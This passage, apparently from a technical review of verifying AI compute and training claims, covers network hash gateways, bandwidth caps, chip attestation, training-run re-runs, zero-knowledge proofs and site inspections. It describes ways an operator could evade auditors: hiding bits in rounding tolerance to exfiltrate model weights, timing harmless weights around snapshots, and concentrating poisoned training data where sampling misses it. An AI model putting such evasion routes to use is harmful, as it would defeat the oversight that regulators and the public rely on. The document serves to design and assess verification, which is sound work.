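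3. The gateway calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
4. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that the gateway isn't leaking secrets.
5. The operator keeps the content, along with an index of the requests and outputs that belong to each hash.
6. Months later, the auditor can choose some hashes and ask for the content behind them. The operator sends it to a secure checking cluster, which re-runs the jobs and compares the resulting hashes without showing the auditor the content.

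If enough samples match and the declared jobs account for the chips' time, little capacity remains for hidden work. The design relies on the auditor being able to choose any hash, because an operator who doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose has to keep all the content.

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 Nvidia chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. If the service sends each token in its own packet of about 200 bytes, the cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes for a year's traffic, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The auditor would need another 200 petabytes to store a separate hash for every token. These are upper limits for text. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the auditor's storage to about 2 petabytes, and more efficient packaging would reduce the operator's storage too.

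Hashing tokens in larger groups also protects privacy, because it makes the content behind a hash harder to guess. The paper estimates that one specialised machine could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens together should prevent this.

The gateway's individual parts already exist, and according to the paper, a demonstration should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far, the design exists only as a software simulation, which handles about 39 megabits a second. The example cluster would need about 8,000 times that speed, although specialised network equipment can already do similar work at 100 gigabits a second.

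The largest known gap is in the model's outputs. Small rounding differences can change the text a re-run produces, so the checking cluster has to tolerate some deviations. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 200 million tokens a second, that is 20 megabits a second, enough to send out the weights of a 400-billion-weight model in less than four days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close this gap. The design also does little to limit hidden messages entering the data centre, and it can't directly stop an undeclared job whose results stay inside.

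### Limiting the bandwidth

The parties could restrict the traffic instead of checking all of it. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this with groups of, for example, 128 chips that have slow outside connections. The right speed for those connections depends on how efficiently the operator packages its text. At 2,000 tokens per chip each second, a 128-chip group generates 256,000 tokens a second.

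| Outside connection for each group | Enough for | Time to send the gradients of a 400-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 410 megabits a second | Every token in its own 200-byte packet | 4.3 hours |
| 8 megabits a second | The same text at about 4 bytes per token | 9 days |

A group of 128 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold this model during training. But if a training step takes ten seconds and the groups have to exchange gradients after every step, they would spend almost all their time waiting, even at the faster speed.

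If the groups instead averaged their weights occasionally and spent half the time waiting for these exchanges, they could complete about 190 in 70 days at the faster speed, but only about four at the slower one. Four exchanges would probably be too few to produce one good model. But if the operator could compress each exchange a hundredfold, it would take only about two hours even over the slower connection.

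A single group running at 40% utilisation could still do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP of training alone in 90 days, which is far below the European threshold but enough for a lot of fine-tuning. The Tülu stage that Erben and colleagues estimated at 5 × 10^20 FLOP would take less than three hours. The groups could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning at another site and, at the faster speed, receive new weights several times a day.

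The slower limit would hamper a lot of legitimate work. Installing a new 400-billion-weight model over the connection would take nine days, so the operator would have to bring in the weights on disks or ask for a temporary fast connection under supervision. A single video stream could use most of the 8 megabits per second. The operator also couldn't run models too large for 128 chips or carry out permitted large training runs. An operator that shares its chips among all workloads, as Anthropic does, couldn't switch the restricted chips to a large training run at night. Bandwidth limits are therefore most practical for clusters that the operator is willing to reserve for text inference.

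### Checks inside the chip

A chip could report its own activity if the auditor had good reason to trust the report. The manufacturer can digitally sign the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip checks this signature when it starts and does not run altered firmware. Attestation then lets the auditor verify what the chip is running. The auditor sends a new random number, and the chip uses a secret key to sign a message containing that number, a hash of its firmware and the requested measurements. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer.

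In Shavit's design, the firmware would also periodically save hashes of the weights held in the chip's memory. The auditor could compare these hashes with the training transcript to check whether the declared run produced those weights.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need similar protection before an auditor could rely on it when the chips' owner might try to deceive them. The monitoring software would have to read the counters without interference, the chip would have to sign the results, and the auditor would need proof that nobody had replaced the classifier. Some current Nvidia chips can already attest to their identity, but Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

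Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in a 2025 report for the British research agency ARIA. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check the instructions and data going to the chip, and could enforce rules as well as report violations. For example, it could stop a training job at an agreed number of FLOP unless the operator had a licence. The parties could update the rules without replacing the chips.

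FlexHEG is still a design, and an operator would have to add it to existing servers or wait for new ones that include it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, and wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months.

Cankaya's stronger objection is that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and holds the keys. China and the United States would each have reason to fear a back door in the other's chips, and inspecting the circuits might not reveal it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of trace chemicals in the silicon. The layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics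 that both sides could trust, but they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

This objection matters much less for a domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer. It is also less serious for a cloud provider checking its customers, because the provider, not the customer, controls the hardware. For rival states, Cankaya proposes that each side use its own processors and compare the results. The two sides would share only simple optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which both can inspect.

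### Totals or a record of every job

Cankaya's system applies this principle to every job on a cluster. Taps would record hashes of the traffic, as in the Oxford design, which Cankaya co-wrote. When the auditor challenged a sample, its content would go to an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. At least three sets of computers, chosen by the operator, the auditor and a third party, would re-run the job and check it against the rules. They would release a short verdict only if their results agreed.

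Cankaya argues that this much detail is necessary because totals, such as training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to verify many rules. Governments might agree to deploy only approved models, or to ban using models for fraud and covert influence campaigns. An approved model does much the same arithmetic whether it writes a fraudulent email or an honest one, so the compute total can't reveal the violation.

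The claim is right for rules about how people use a model, but much less convincing for a limit on training compute, which is a total. To check such a limit, an auditor has to know how many FLOP went into training and whether that figure is reliable. Metering power, checking job records and re-running samples of the large jobs could provide much of that evidence without a record of every customer's request.

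Money is probably not the main obstacle to recording everything. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The work may be a greater burden, because the operator's engineers would have to explain all outgoing traffic, including remote logins and file transfers, and record every setting that affects the rounding of results. Cankaya leaves open how practical this is. For training, the auditor would also have to put the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much heavier traffic inside it.

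The intrusion is harder to justify because the operator has to keep customers' conversations that it might otherwise have deleted, even though the auditor receives only hashes. A year of such records would be a target for theft and court orders. People in Europe can often require a company to delete their personal data, and an operator that did so couldn't answer a challenge about the deleted conversation. Cankaya's design treats missing content as a failed challenge, so a treaty would need an exception for legal deletions, which a dishonest operator could try to abuse.

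The parties could reduce the intrusion by limiting how long the operator keeps the content and how much of it the auditor may challenge. If 1% of the hashes belong to falsely declared work, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the auditor needs about 3,000 challenges for the same chance. To check compliance with a limit on large training runs, the auditor could also concentrate the challenges on periods when the power measurements don't match the log, and leave most customers' conversations unopened.

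## Re-running samples of a declared training run

Power and network measurements can show that a cluster was probably training something, but they can't show that the operator's training log is true. To test the log, an auditor can repeat part of the run. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains for some steps on the data listed in the log, and compares the resulting weights with the operator's next checkpoint. Repeating the whole 70-day example run on 40,000 chips would take another 67.2 million chip-hours, so the auditor has to work with a sample.

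### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to let developers prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed, and check training work they had given to strangers. The procedure has five steps.

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data went into each step, and hashes of that data.
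2. The auditor checks the starting weights. Either they pass a statistical test for randomness, or they come from an earlier model that has its own proof.
3. The auditor chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. For each of these, the auditor loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training steps.
5. The auditor accepts the segment if the distance between the new weights and the operator's is below a set tolerance.

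The tolerance allows for small rounding differences between computers. It should be large enough for honest operators to pass but small enough to catch false records. Jia and colleagues recommend setting it before the check begins, because the right value depends on the chips, the model and the length of a segment.

They also point out that an auditor who picks enough segments at random can be confident in the result. Their algorithm instead re-runs the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Genuine training usually moves the weights in small steps, so a forger who tries to save work is likely to leave larger jumps. But an operator that knows this rule can try to keep the weight changes in its false segments small, so an auditor should choose at least some segments at random.

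### How many segments to repeat

With hourly checkpoints, the example run has 1,680 segments. If a fraction f of them is false and the auditor re-runs s at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^s. The table gives the exact chances, assuming that a re-run always exposes a false segment.

| Segments re-run | 1 false segment | 17 false (1%) | 84 false (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
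| 17 (1%) | 1% | 16% | 58% |
| 84 (5%) | 5% | 58% | 99% |
| 168 (10%) | 10% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Re-running 17 segments takes 680,000 chip-hours, or 28 days on a checking cluster with 1,000 chips of the same type.

Sampling works best against violations that affect the whole run. Suppose the operator secretly replaced 400 billion of the 40 trillion training tokens with attack code. If the operator spread the code evenly, every segment would contain some, and re-running a single segment could reveal the change if the resulting difference exceeded the tolerance. But the run processes about 24 billion tokens an hour, so the operator could instead fit all the attack code into 17 hour-long segments. An auditor who re-ran 17 random segments would have only a 16% chance of finding any of it.

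Using the log to choose which steps to re-run can save time, but not always. Xia and colleagues compared purely random selection with checks concentrated on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. They set both methods to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. When the false steps used four times the declared learning rate, the guided audits took 49% or 67% less time, depending on the number of false steps. When the operator had skipped some updates, which didn't stand out in the log, the guided audit took 38% longer. They set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

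### Weight snapshots and the training transcript

Proof-of-Learning starts from whatever record the operator submits, and nothing connects that record to particular chips. Shavit's weight hashes would connect them. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and keep a hash of them where the operator can't change it. The timing has to be random because an operator that knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

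Shavit assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Over 70 days, the 40,000 chips would take about 280,000 snapshots, and each chip would have less than a 0.1% chance of taking none. Inspectors would therefore need to examine only a sample of the chips.

For each snapshot the auditor selects, the operator has to hand over the copied weights, which must match the hash exactly, and a training transcript that leads to them. The auditor re-runs parts of the transcript and checks that the result agrees with the copy within the tolerance. The operator needs transcripts for its small runs too, because one chip holds only part of a model, and that part doesn't reveal how large the run was.

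The firmware would have to find the weights in memory, even though different programs store them in different places. It would also have to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to do this and expected some chips would have to be exempt.

Shavit calls the auditor's task Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution consists of rules for how the operator trains and reports, and a test for the auditor. The test must accept a genuine transcript with high probability and finish within a set amount of computing time. Nobody should be able to construct, within a separate time limit, a transcript with substantially different data or settings that the test would probably accept.

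Auditing a declared training run is harder than Proof-of-Learning. A thief who claims someone else's model doesn't have the real transcript, and has little reason to forge one if that costs more than training a model honestly. In an audit, the operator has the real transcript and can start its forgery from there. It may also be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide what it did. But the auditor can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, so the operator has to submit its transcript without knowing all the tests.

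Committing to the data before the run makes such a forgery much harder, because the operator doesn't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. Shavit suggests that the chip's firmware also log the hash of the commitment, which would prove that the operator committed to the data before the snapshot.

### Testing the declared data

Published attacks have defeated early versions of Proof-of-Learning, so passing the original test is weak evidence on its own. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) repaired several of Proof-of-Learning's weaknesses in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, is that the operator should pass the auditor's tests only if it has truthfully reported the data that produced the model.

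Their first repair prevents the operator from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. A public formula computes a seed from the hashes of all the training data and a short number that the operator picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character anywhere in the data set gives a completely different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.

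Choi and colleagues also found a way to check the order of the data with little compute and no training. A model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. This advantage is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model saw the text, and then it fades. The auditor can therefore take a small sample of the declared data and measure how well successive checkpoints predict it.

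Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues found the same effect in published Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. They then tested several kinds of false record.

| False record | Prediction test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented checkpoints | Detects them with 1% of the data | Re-running the segment |
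| Parts of two runs joined together | Detects the break | A sudden jump in the weights |
| Less training data than declared | Flags even 5% missing from a segment | Re-running confirms it |
| More training data than declared | Doesn't detect it | Larger weight changes, and re-running the segment |

To test for undeclared data, Choi and colleagues increased the data in one segment by 50% with similar text or by 5% with computer code. Re-running the segment revealed both additions.

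The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, excluding any re-runs. For the example run, that would be about 870,000 chip-hours. But the example model has 400 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model the tests have been tried on, so the auditor would first have to confirm that they work at that size.

Undeclared data remains the main gap. Auditors can't use the prediction test to look for text they don't know about, and the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect hidden backdoors. Like other advance commitments to data, the seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

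### Why identical runs diverge

Even an honest re-run usually gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

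Each training step starts from the previous result, so the small differences grow over a long run. *SciCheck* notes that a few steps from a known checkpoint can still be reproduced except for rounding, which is why auditors compare short segments. Auditing would be easier if the results matched exactly, because auditors would not have to allow a tolerance that a false record could fall within.

Exact matches are possible if the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of operations and saved complete checkpoints. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. For the 7-billion-weight model, these measures made training 13 to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. The same slowdown would extend the example run from 70 days to between 79 and 105 days. However, fine-tuning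 results may not carry over to pre-training on 40,000 chips.

In another test, they planted three false entries in the records of a 100-step run. After sealing the records, they drew ten steps at random. The checker accepted the first seven it examined and rejected the eighth, where the log gave the size of the weight change as zero and the re-run gave 0.085. By then it had repeated 34 steps, because it had to start from an earlier checkpoint each time. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. Checking the same number of sampled steps would take a much smaller share of a longer run.

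Getting exact matches on different types of chip takes much more computing time. *OPEN-1B*, from the company Gensyn, describes a model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for about a month. Gensyn's software performs every sum in the same order on any supported device, so an auditor can repeat any training step on a single Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. The single device has to do the work of all 48 chips in turn, which would take one H100 roughly 22 minutes, judging by the original step time.

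Gensyn measured its training as about five times slower than training with well-optimised standard software. At that pace, the example run would take almost a year. Gensyn's run also used only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, 2,500 times less than the European threshold. Gensyn's library of exactly reproducible operations is proprietary, so a suspicious auditor would want to inspect it before relying on it.

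*Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the same problem from the auditor's side. Xia and colleagues report that it exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training and inference, but a complete re-run also has to reproduce the other operations.

Reproducible inference matters most for auditing reinforcement learning, because the model's own outputs become its training data. If a rounding difference changes one token, all the later tokens may change. The auditor can avoid this by giving the model the recorded text and checking one token at a time. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an exact check of the task environment, tested in two small simulated environments. The checker starts from the same random seed, repeats each recorded action, and compares the resulting state and reward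 with the record. A match shows that the record is reproducible, but not that the declared training procedure produced it.

### A cluster that both sides trust

To re-run a segment, the auditor needs the weights, data and code, which are the operator's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes a separate cluster that both parties have inspected and that has no outside connection. The operator brings its files to the cluster, which checks them against hashes the auditor already holds and re-runs the chosen segments. The same cluster can search the data for forbidden material and test the finished model. The auditor learns only whether each check succeeded.

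The cluster needs at least 80 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the example model during training, and 1,000 would be more practical. If an exact match depends on using the operator's type of chip, a rival state may have to trust chips that it suspects of having a back door. Cankaya's isolated room, with separate computers for each side, would reduce this risk. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

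Long segments also take a long time to re-run. If the operator saved only one checkpoint a day, each segment of the example run would take 960,000 chip-hours, or 40 days on the checking cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest having the operator repeat the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. With one checkpoint a minute, the auditor could re-run any single minute in about 40 minutes. An operator with a false record might confine the discrepancy to one of the day's 1,440 minutes. But the weights would then probably change unusually fast in that minute, which the auditor could see without re-running it.

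### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of training could make the shared cluster unnecessary. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a way to prove that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed data set, without revealing anything else about either. The operator produces the proof on its own computers and the auditor checks it mathematically, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

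The drawback is that the proof takes a long time to produce. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the entire training process, from the data and the random seed to the final model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by covering only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. Each step of 2,048 tokens still took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the number of added weights. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days. Checking the proof of a single step took less than 8 milliseconds on a laptop.

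*zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives results for models with up to 13 billion weights. It measures the resources that individual operations use on artificial data and adds them up, rather than proving complete training runs. It uses one text of 512 tokens at a time, whereas a typical training step of *OPEN-1B*, a much smaller model, used 4.7 million tokens, about 9,200 times as many.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that zero-knowledge proofs can work for the largest runs. They also say that enforcement currently relies on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. Sampling would reduce the compute needed for the proofs. If proving a step took 1,000 times as much compute as training it, proving every step would be impractical, but proving a random 0.1% would take about as much compute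 as the run itself. Cankaya treats re-running samples in isolated rooms as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, to use if they mature.

### What a matching re-run proves

If a re-run matches, the operator's record of that segment is consistent with its data, code and checkpoints. If many randomly chosen segments match, it is unlikely that large parts of the record are false. Xia and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the whole history correct or show how much compute the operator used.

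Timing the re-run gives the auditor some evidence of how much compute the declared run used. An hour of the example run should take about 40,000 chip-hours to repeat on the same type of chip. If it takes only 30,000, the declared job may have left a quarter of the chips' time free. Over 70 days, that would be enough for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of other work.

But the difference may also come from the size of the checking cluster. In Gensyn's tests, utilisation with standard software fell from 40.5% on one server to 26.6% on six because the servers had to exchange data over a slow network. An auditor who timed that job on one server would have underestimated the chip-hours it needed on six by about a third. The timing is therefore most useful when the auditor can repeat a short segment on the original cluster, under supervision.

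No re-run can reveal a job that the operator never declared. The example run used 40,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips. Every segment could match its re-run while the other 60,000 chips did 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared training in the same 70 days.

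## Inspecting sites and chips

An auditor can learn about those 60,000 chips only by going to look at them. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and put up security cameras as soon as someone lets them in, whereas most of the verification methods reviewed in their paper need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

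### What inspectors do on a visit

Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster has eight chips per server and four servers per rack, which makes 3,125 racks. A full visit would go roughly as follows.

1. Compare the building with its declared design. The inspectors walk through it with the floor plans and look for rooms, power lines and cooling pipes that the plans don't show. An undeclared room with a 6-megawatt supply could hold 5,000 H100s.
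2. Count the racks. At a minute per rack, two inspectors need about 26 hours.
3. Match serial numbers to the chip registry. The inspectors choose the chips, and the operator has to produce them.
4. Trace the cabling. The network cables show which halls can work on one job and how much data can leave the building.
5. Check seals and sensors. A broken seal on a power meter or network tap suggests that someone has opened it since the last visit.
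6. Compare logs on the spot. The inspectors pick a rack and a time, such as 3 a.m. last Tuesday, find the job in the scheduler log, and check it against the power meter.
7. Interview staff. Technicians and engineers separately describe what the cluster has been doing.

Inspectors can check the plans, count chips, read serial numbers, trace cables and interview staff without new technology. They can also compare logs, although this works much better if the operator has been sending daily hash commitments. Seals and cameras are already routine in nuclear inspections. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Inspectors still lack a sensor that rival states would both trust to show what a chip is computing.

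Inspectors can read a serial number through software or from the chip itself. Software is faster, but the operator controls it. Reading the chip itself means opening the server, which interrupts its work, so inspectors would do this only for a sample. The list for a fleet of 400,000 chips could accumulate 5,600 wrong entries in a year, or 1.4%. Checking 164 random chips would then give a 90% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors could learn little about the total from this sample, because finding two wrong entries would be consistent with anything from about 600 to 17,000 in the whole fleet.

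A count is also valid only for the day of the visit. An operator with two sites could move servers from one to the other between visits, and the inspectors would count them twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or keeping cameras at the loading docks. They also have to open some servers to rule out dummies like those in the Super Micro case.

### Examining a chip

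Shavit wants inspectors to examine the chip as well as its label, because an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's electronic protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide afterwards, so the inspector looks for signs of tampering with the firmware protection. The inspector also reads the hashes of the weight snapshots and confirms the serial number, which also shows that the operator hasn't secretly sold the chip.

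The inspector can do this at the data centre, or the operator can send the chip to a neutral site. Sending it away suits operators that don't want foreign inspectors in the building, and they can remove the storage drives first, but it takes the server out of use for longer.

This approach assumes that some operators will break into their chips and is meant to make the damage visible. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware, and that it would be unrealistic to demand chips that nobody can break into. The IAEA relies on the same principle. The approach works only if inspectors see the chips often enough.

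### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips an auditor has to sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm ÷ T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of detecting the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 2.56 × 10^24 |
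| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (H100) |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Weight snapshots per chip per day, on average | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The example run is the size of the one that trained PaLM, a language model Google published in 2022. At full speed, it takes H ÷ (a × T) = 988 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.99% chance of having taken part. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot in that time is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.94% chance that an inspected chip holds evidence of the run. The auditor then needs to inspect ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9906), or about 244, chips every 30 days, which is 2,971 a year.

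Larger runs involve more chips, so the auditor can inspect fewer:

| Size of run | Inspections a year if the run takes 30 days | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,971 | 2,984 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 750 | 763 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 45 | 59 |

Shavit's table gives 60 inspections a year for the largest run. That figure assumes the run lasts a year, for which the formula gives 59.01, apparently rounded up. A run that takes 30 days occupies 49% of the chips instead of 4%, and 45 inspections a year are enough. The length hardly matters for the PaLM-sized run, because spreading it over a year instead of 30 days uses a twelfth as many chips but gives the auditor twelve times as many chances to pick one of them.

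Speeding up the run doesn't help the operator either. The PaLM-sized run would take about seven hours on all 100,000 chips at full speed. About 2.9% of the chips would save a snapshot in that time, three times the share in the 30-day case.

The estimate is conservative because it assumes that chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the operator would need 2.5 times as many chips for 30 days, and about 1,180 inspections a year would be enough. However, a snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the legal limit, H, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. An auditor who wants the same guarantee for every run above 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP has to set H at half that amount and inspect about 6,000 chips a year.

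The calculation also depends on firmware that saves the snapshots, and chips don't have it yet. Until they do, inspectors can confirm where a chip is and who has it, but not whether it was used in a forbidden run.

### How many inspectors the world would need

Several operators might each contribute a few chips to the same run. To catch this, Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one fleet. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculates that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

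In his formula, the number of inspections depends on the fleet's total computing power. Replacing every three old chips with one that is three times as fast doesn't change that number, because the operator then needs a third as many chips for its run, out of a fleet a third as large. The estimate can therefore use H100 equivalents, and each million of them requires about 7,600 inspections a year for runs of 10^25 FLOP.

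| World stock in H100 equivalents | Inspectors for runs of 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (in operation at the end of 2025) | 1,220 | 122 | 12 |
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 2,300 | 232 | 23 |
| 50 million (sold by the end of 2026, if growth continues) | 3,820 | 382 | 38 |

So his comparison with the IAEA still holds for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but it may not for long. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the same limit would require about 950 inspectors by the end of 2027. A regulator could raise the limit as the stock grows, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the limit at the same level of capability, the regulator would each year have to cut it to a third and increase the number of inspectors about 7.5-fold.

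### Permanent monitoring in the MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop the development of such AI until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

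Random sampling would be a poor way to enforce such low limits. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000-chip cluster can do 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so a monthly inspection could come weeks too late. The draft therefore provides for continuous on-site monitoring, with options including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared jobs. Before each run above 10^22 FLOP starts, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing at the facility. The cluster could complete the smallest of these runs in about four minutes, so the inspectors could quickly become a bottleneck even for permitted research.

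If the draft treaty's technical body decides that it can't verify how certain chips are being used, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors or sensors have to confirm that they stay off. Power meters are well suited to this check. The rule reverses the burden of proof, because the operator can use its chips only while verification works, whereas with random inspections it can use them until the auditor finds a violation. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, switching off the 100,000-chip cluster costs about $4.8 million a day, even if the only problem is a faulty sensor.

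Permanent monitoring also takes more people than sampling. Keeping two inspectors at a site around the clock requires about ten employees. At most 160 sites could have had 100,000 chips each at the end of 2025, and monitoring them this way would take roughly 1,650 inspectors, compared with 122 for sampling at a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Spreading the chips across smaller sites would multiply the number of inspectors needed, which is one reason the draft allows the technical body to make countries move their chips into fewer facilities. Using cameras and having inspectors work normal hours would reduce the number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and at that rate the 160 sites would need 320.

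One weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States and China can each veto decisions by the technical body, so either could presumably block an order to switch off its own chips. The other country would at least learn from the veto that something was wrong. Scher and colleagues also propose that both countries run their own verification alongside the treaty's, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it receives.

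They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. Someone who doesn't share their view of the danger has little reason to accept these drawbacks. But the estimate of how many inspectors are needed applies to anyone who wants a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. Sampling the 50 million H100 equivalents in the table would take 3,820 inspectors, who would still find violations only after they had happened.

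### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors rely on material accountancy. They take the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they measure. Some difference is normal, because nobody can weigh everything in a chemical plant exactly. Chips are easier to account for because they are whole items with serial numbers, but the computation they perform is harder because it leaves no material to measure. An inspector can find uranium particles on a wall long after the uranium is gone, but a chip that has finished a training run looks the same as one that was idle, unless it saved a snapshot of the run.

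Nuclear design checks apply more readily to data centres. Under IAEA safeguards, governments supply a nuclear plant's design in advance, and inspectors compare the building with it. The agency also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. A data centre could have a single network room, one loading dock and a separate power meter for each hall. Adding these to a finished building costs more, so a government that might want inspections in five years has a reason to publish guidelines for data centres now.

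The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors continuously monitor the gates of certain factories. They could weigh and in some cases X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but couldn't enter the factories. Gate monitoring would work for racks of chips but not for the result of a training run, because a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a drive in someone's pocket.

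The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for managed access, which lets a site protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The site may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. Data centres could adopt most of these measures, but logging off the computers would hide much of the evidence that AI inspectors need.

The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Its executive council can stop an inspection only with a three-quarters majority. The MIRI draft borrows the idea and requires access within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections per country each year. During those 24 hours, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But an inspection needs the consent of every member of the draft's own executive council, which initially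 consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory, which makes the draft much less suited than the chemical rule to catching a powerful member that cheats.

A challenge inspection is also better at finding hidden chips than hidden jobs. An operator could not remove 100,000 chips from a watched building in a day, but could stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Inspectors would find an undeclared cluster but might never learn what it had been used for. Finding the cluster is enough to enforce a rule that bans undeclared clusters. To resolve a dispute about training on a declared cluster, inspectors would need sealed sensors and hash commitments that were in place before the challenge.

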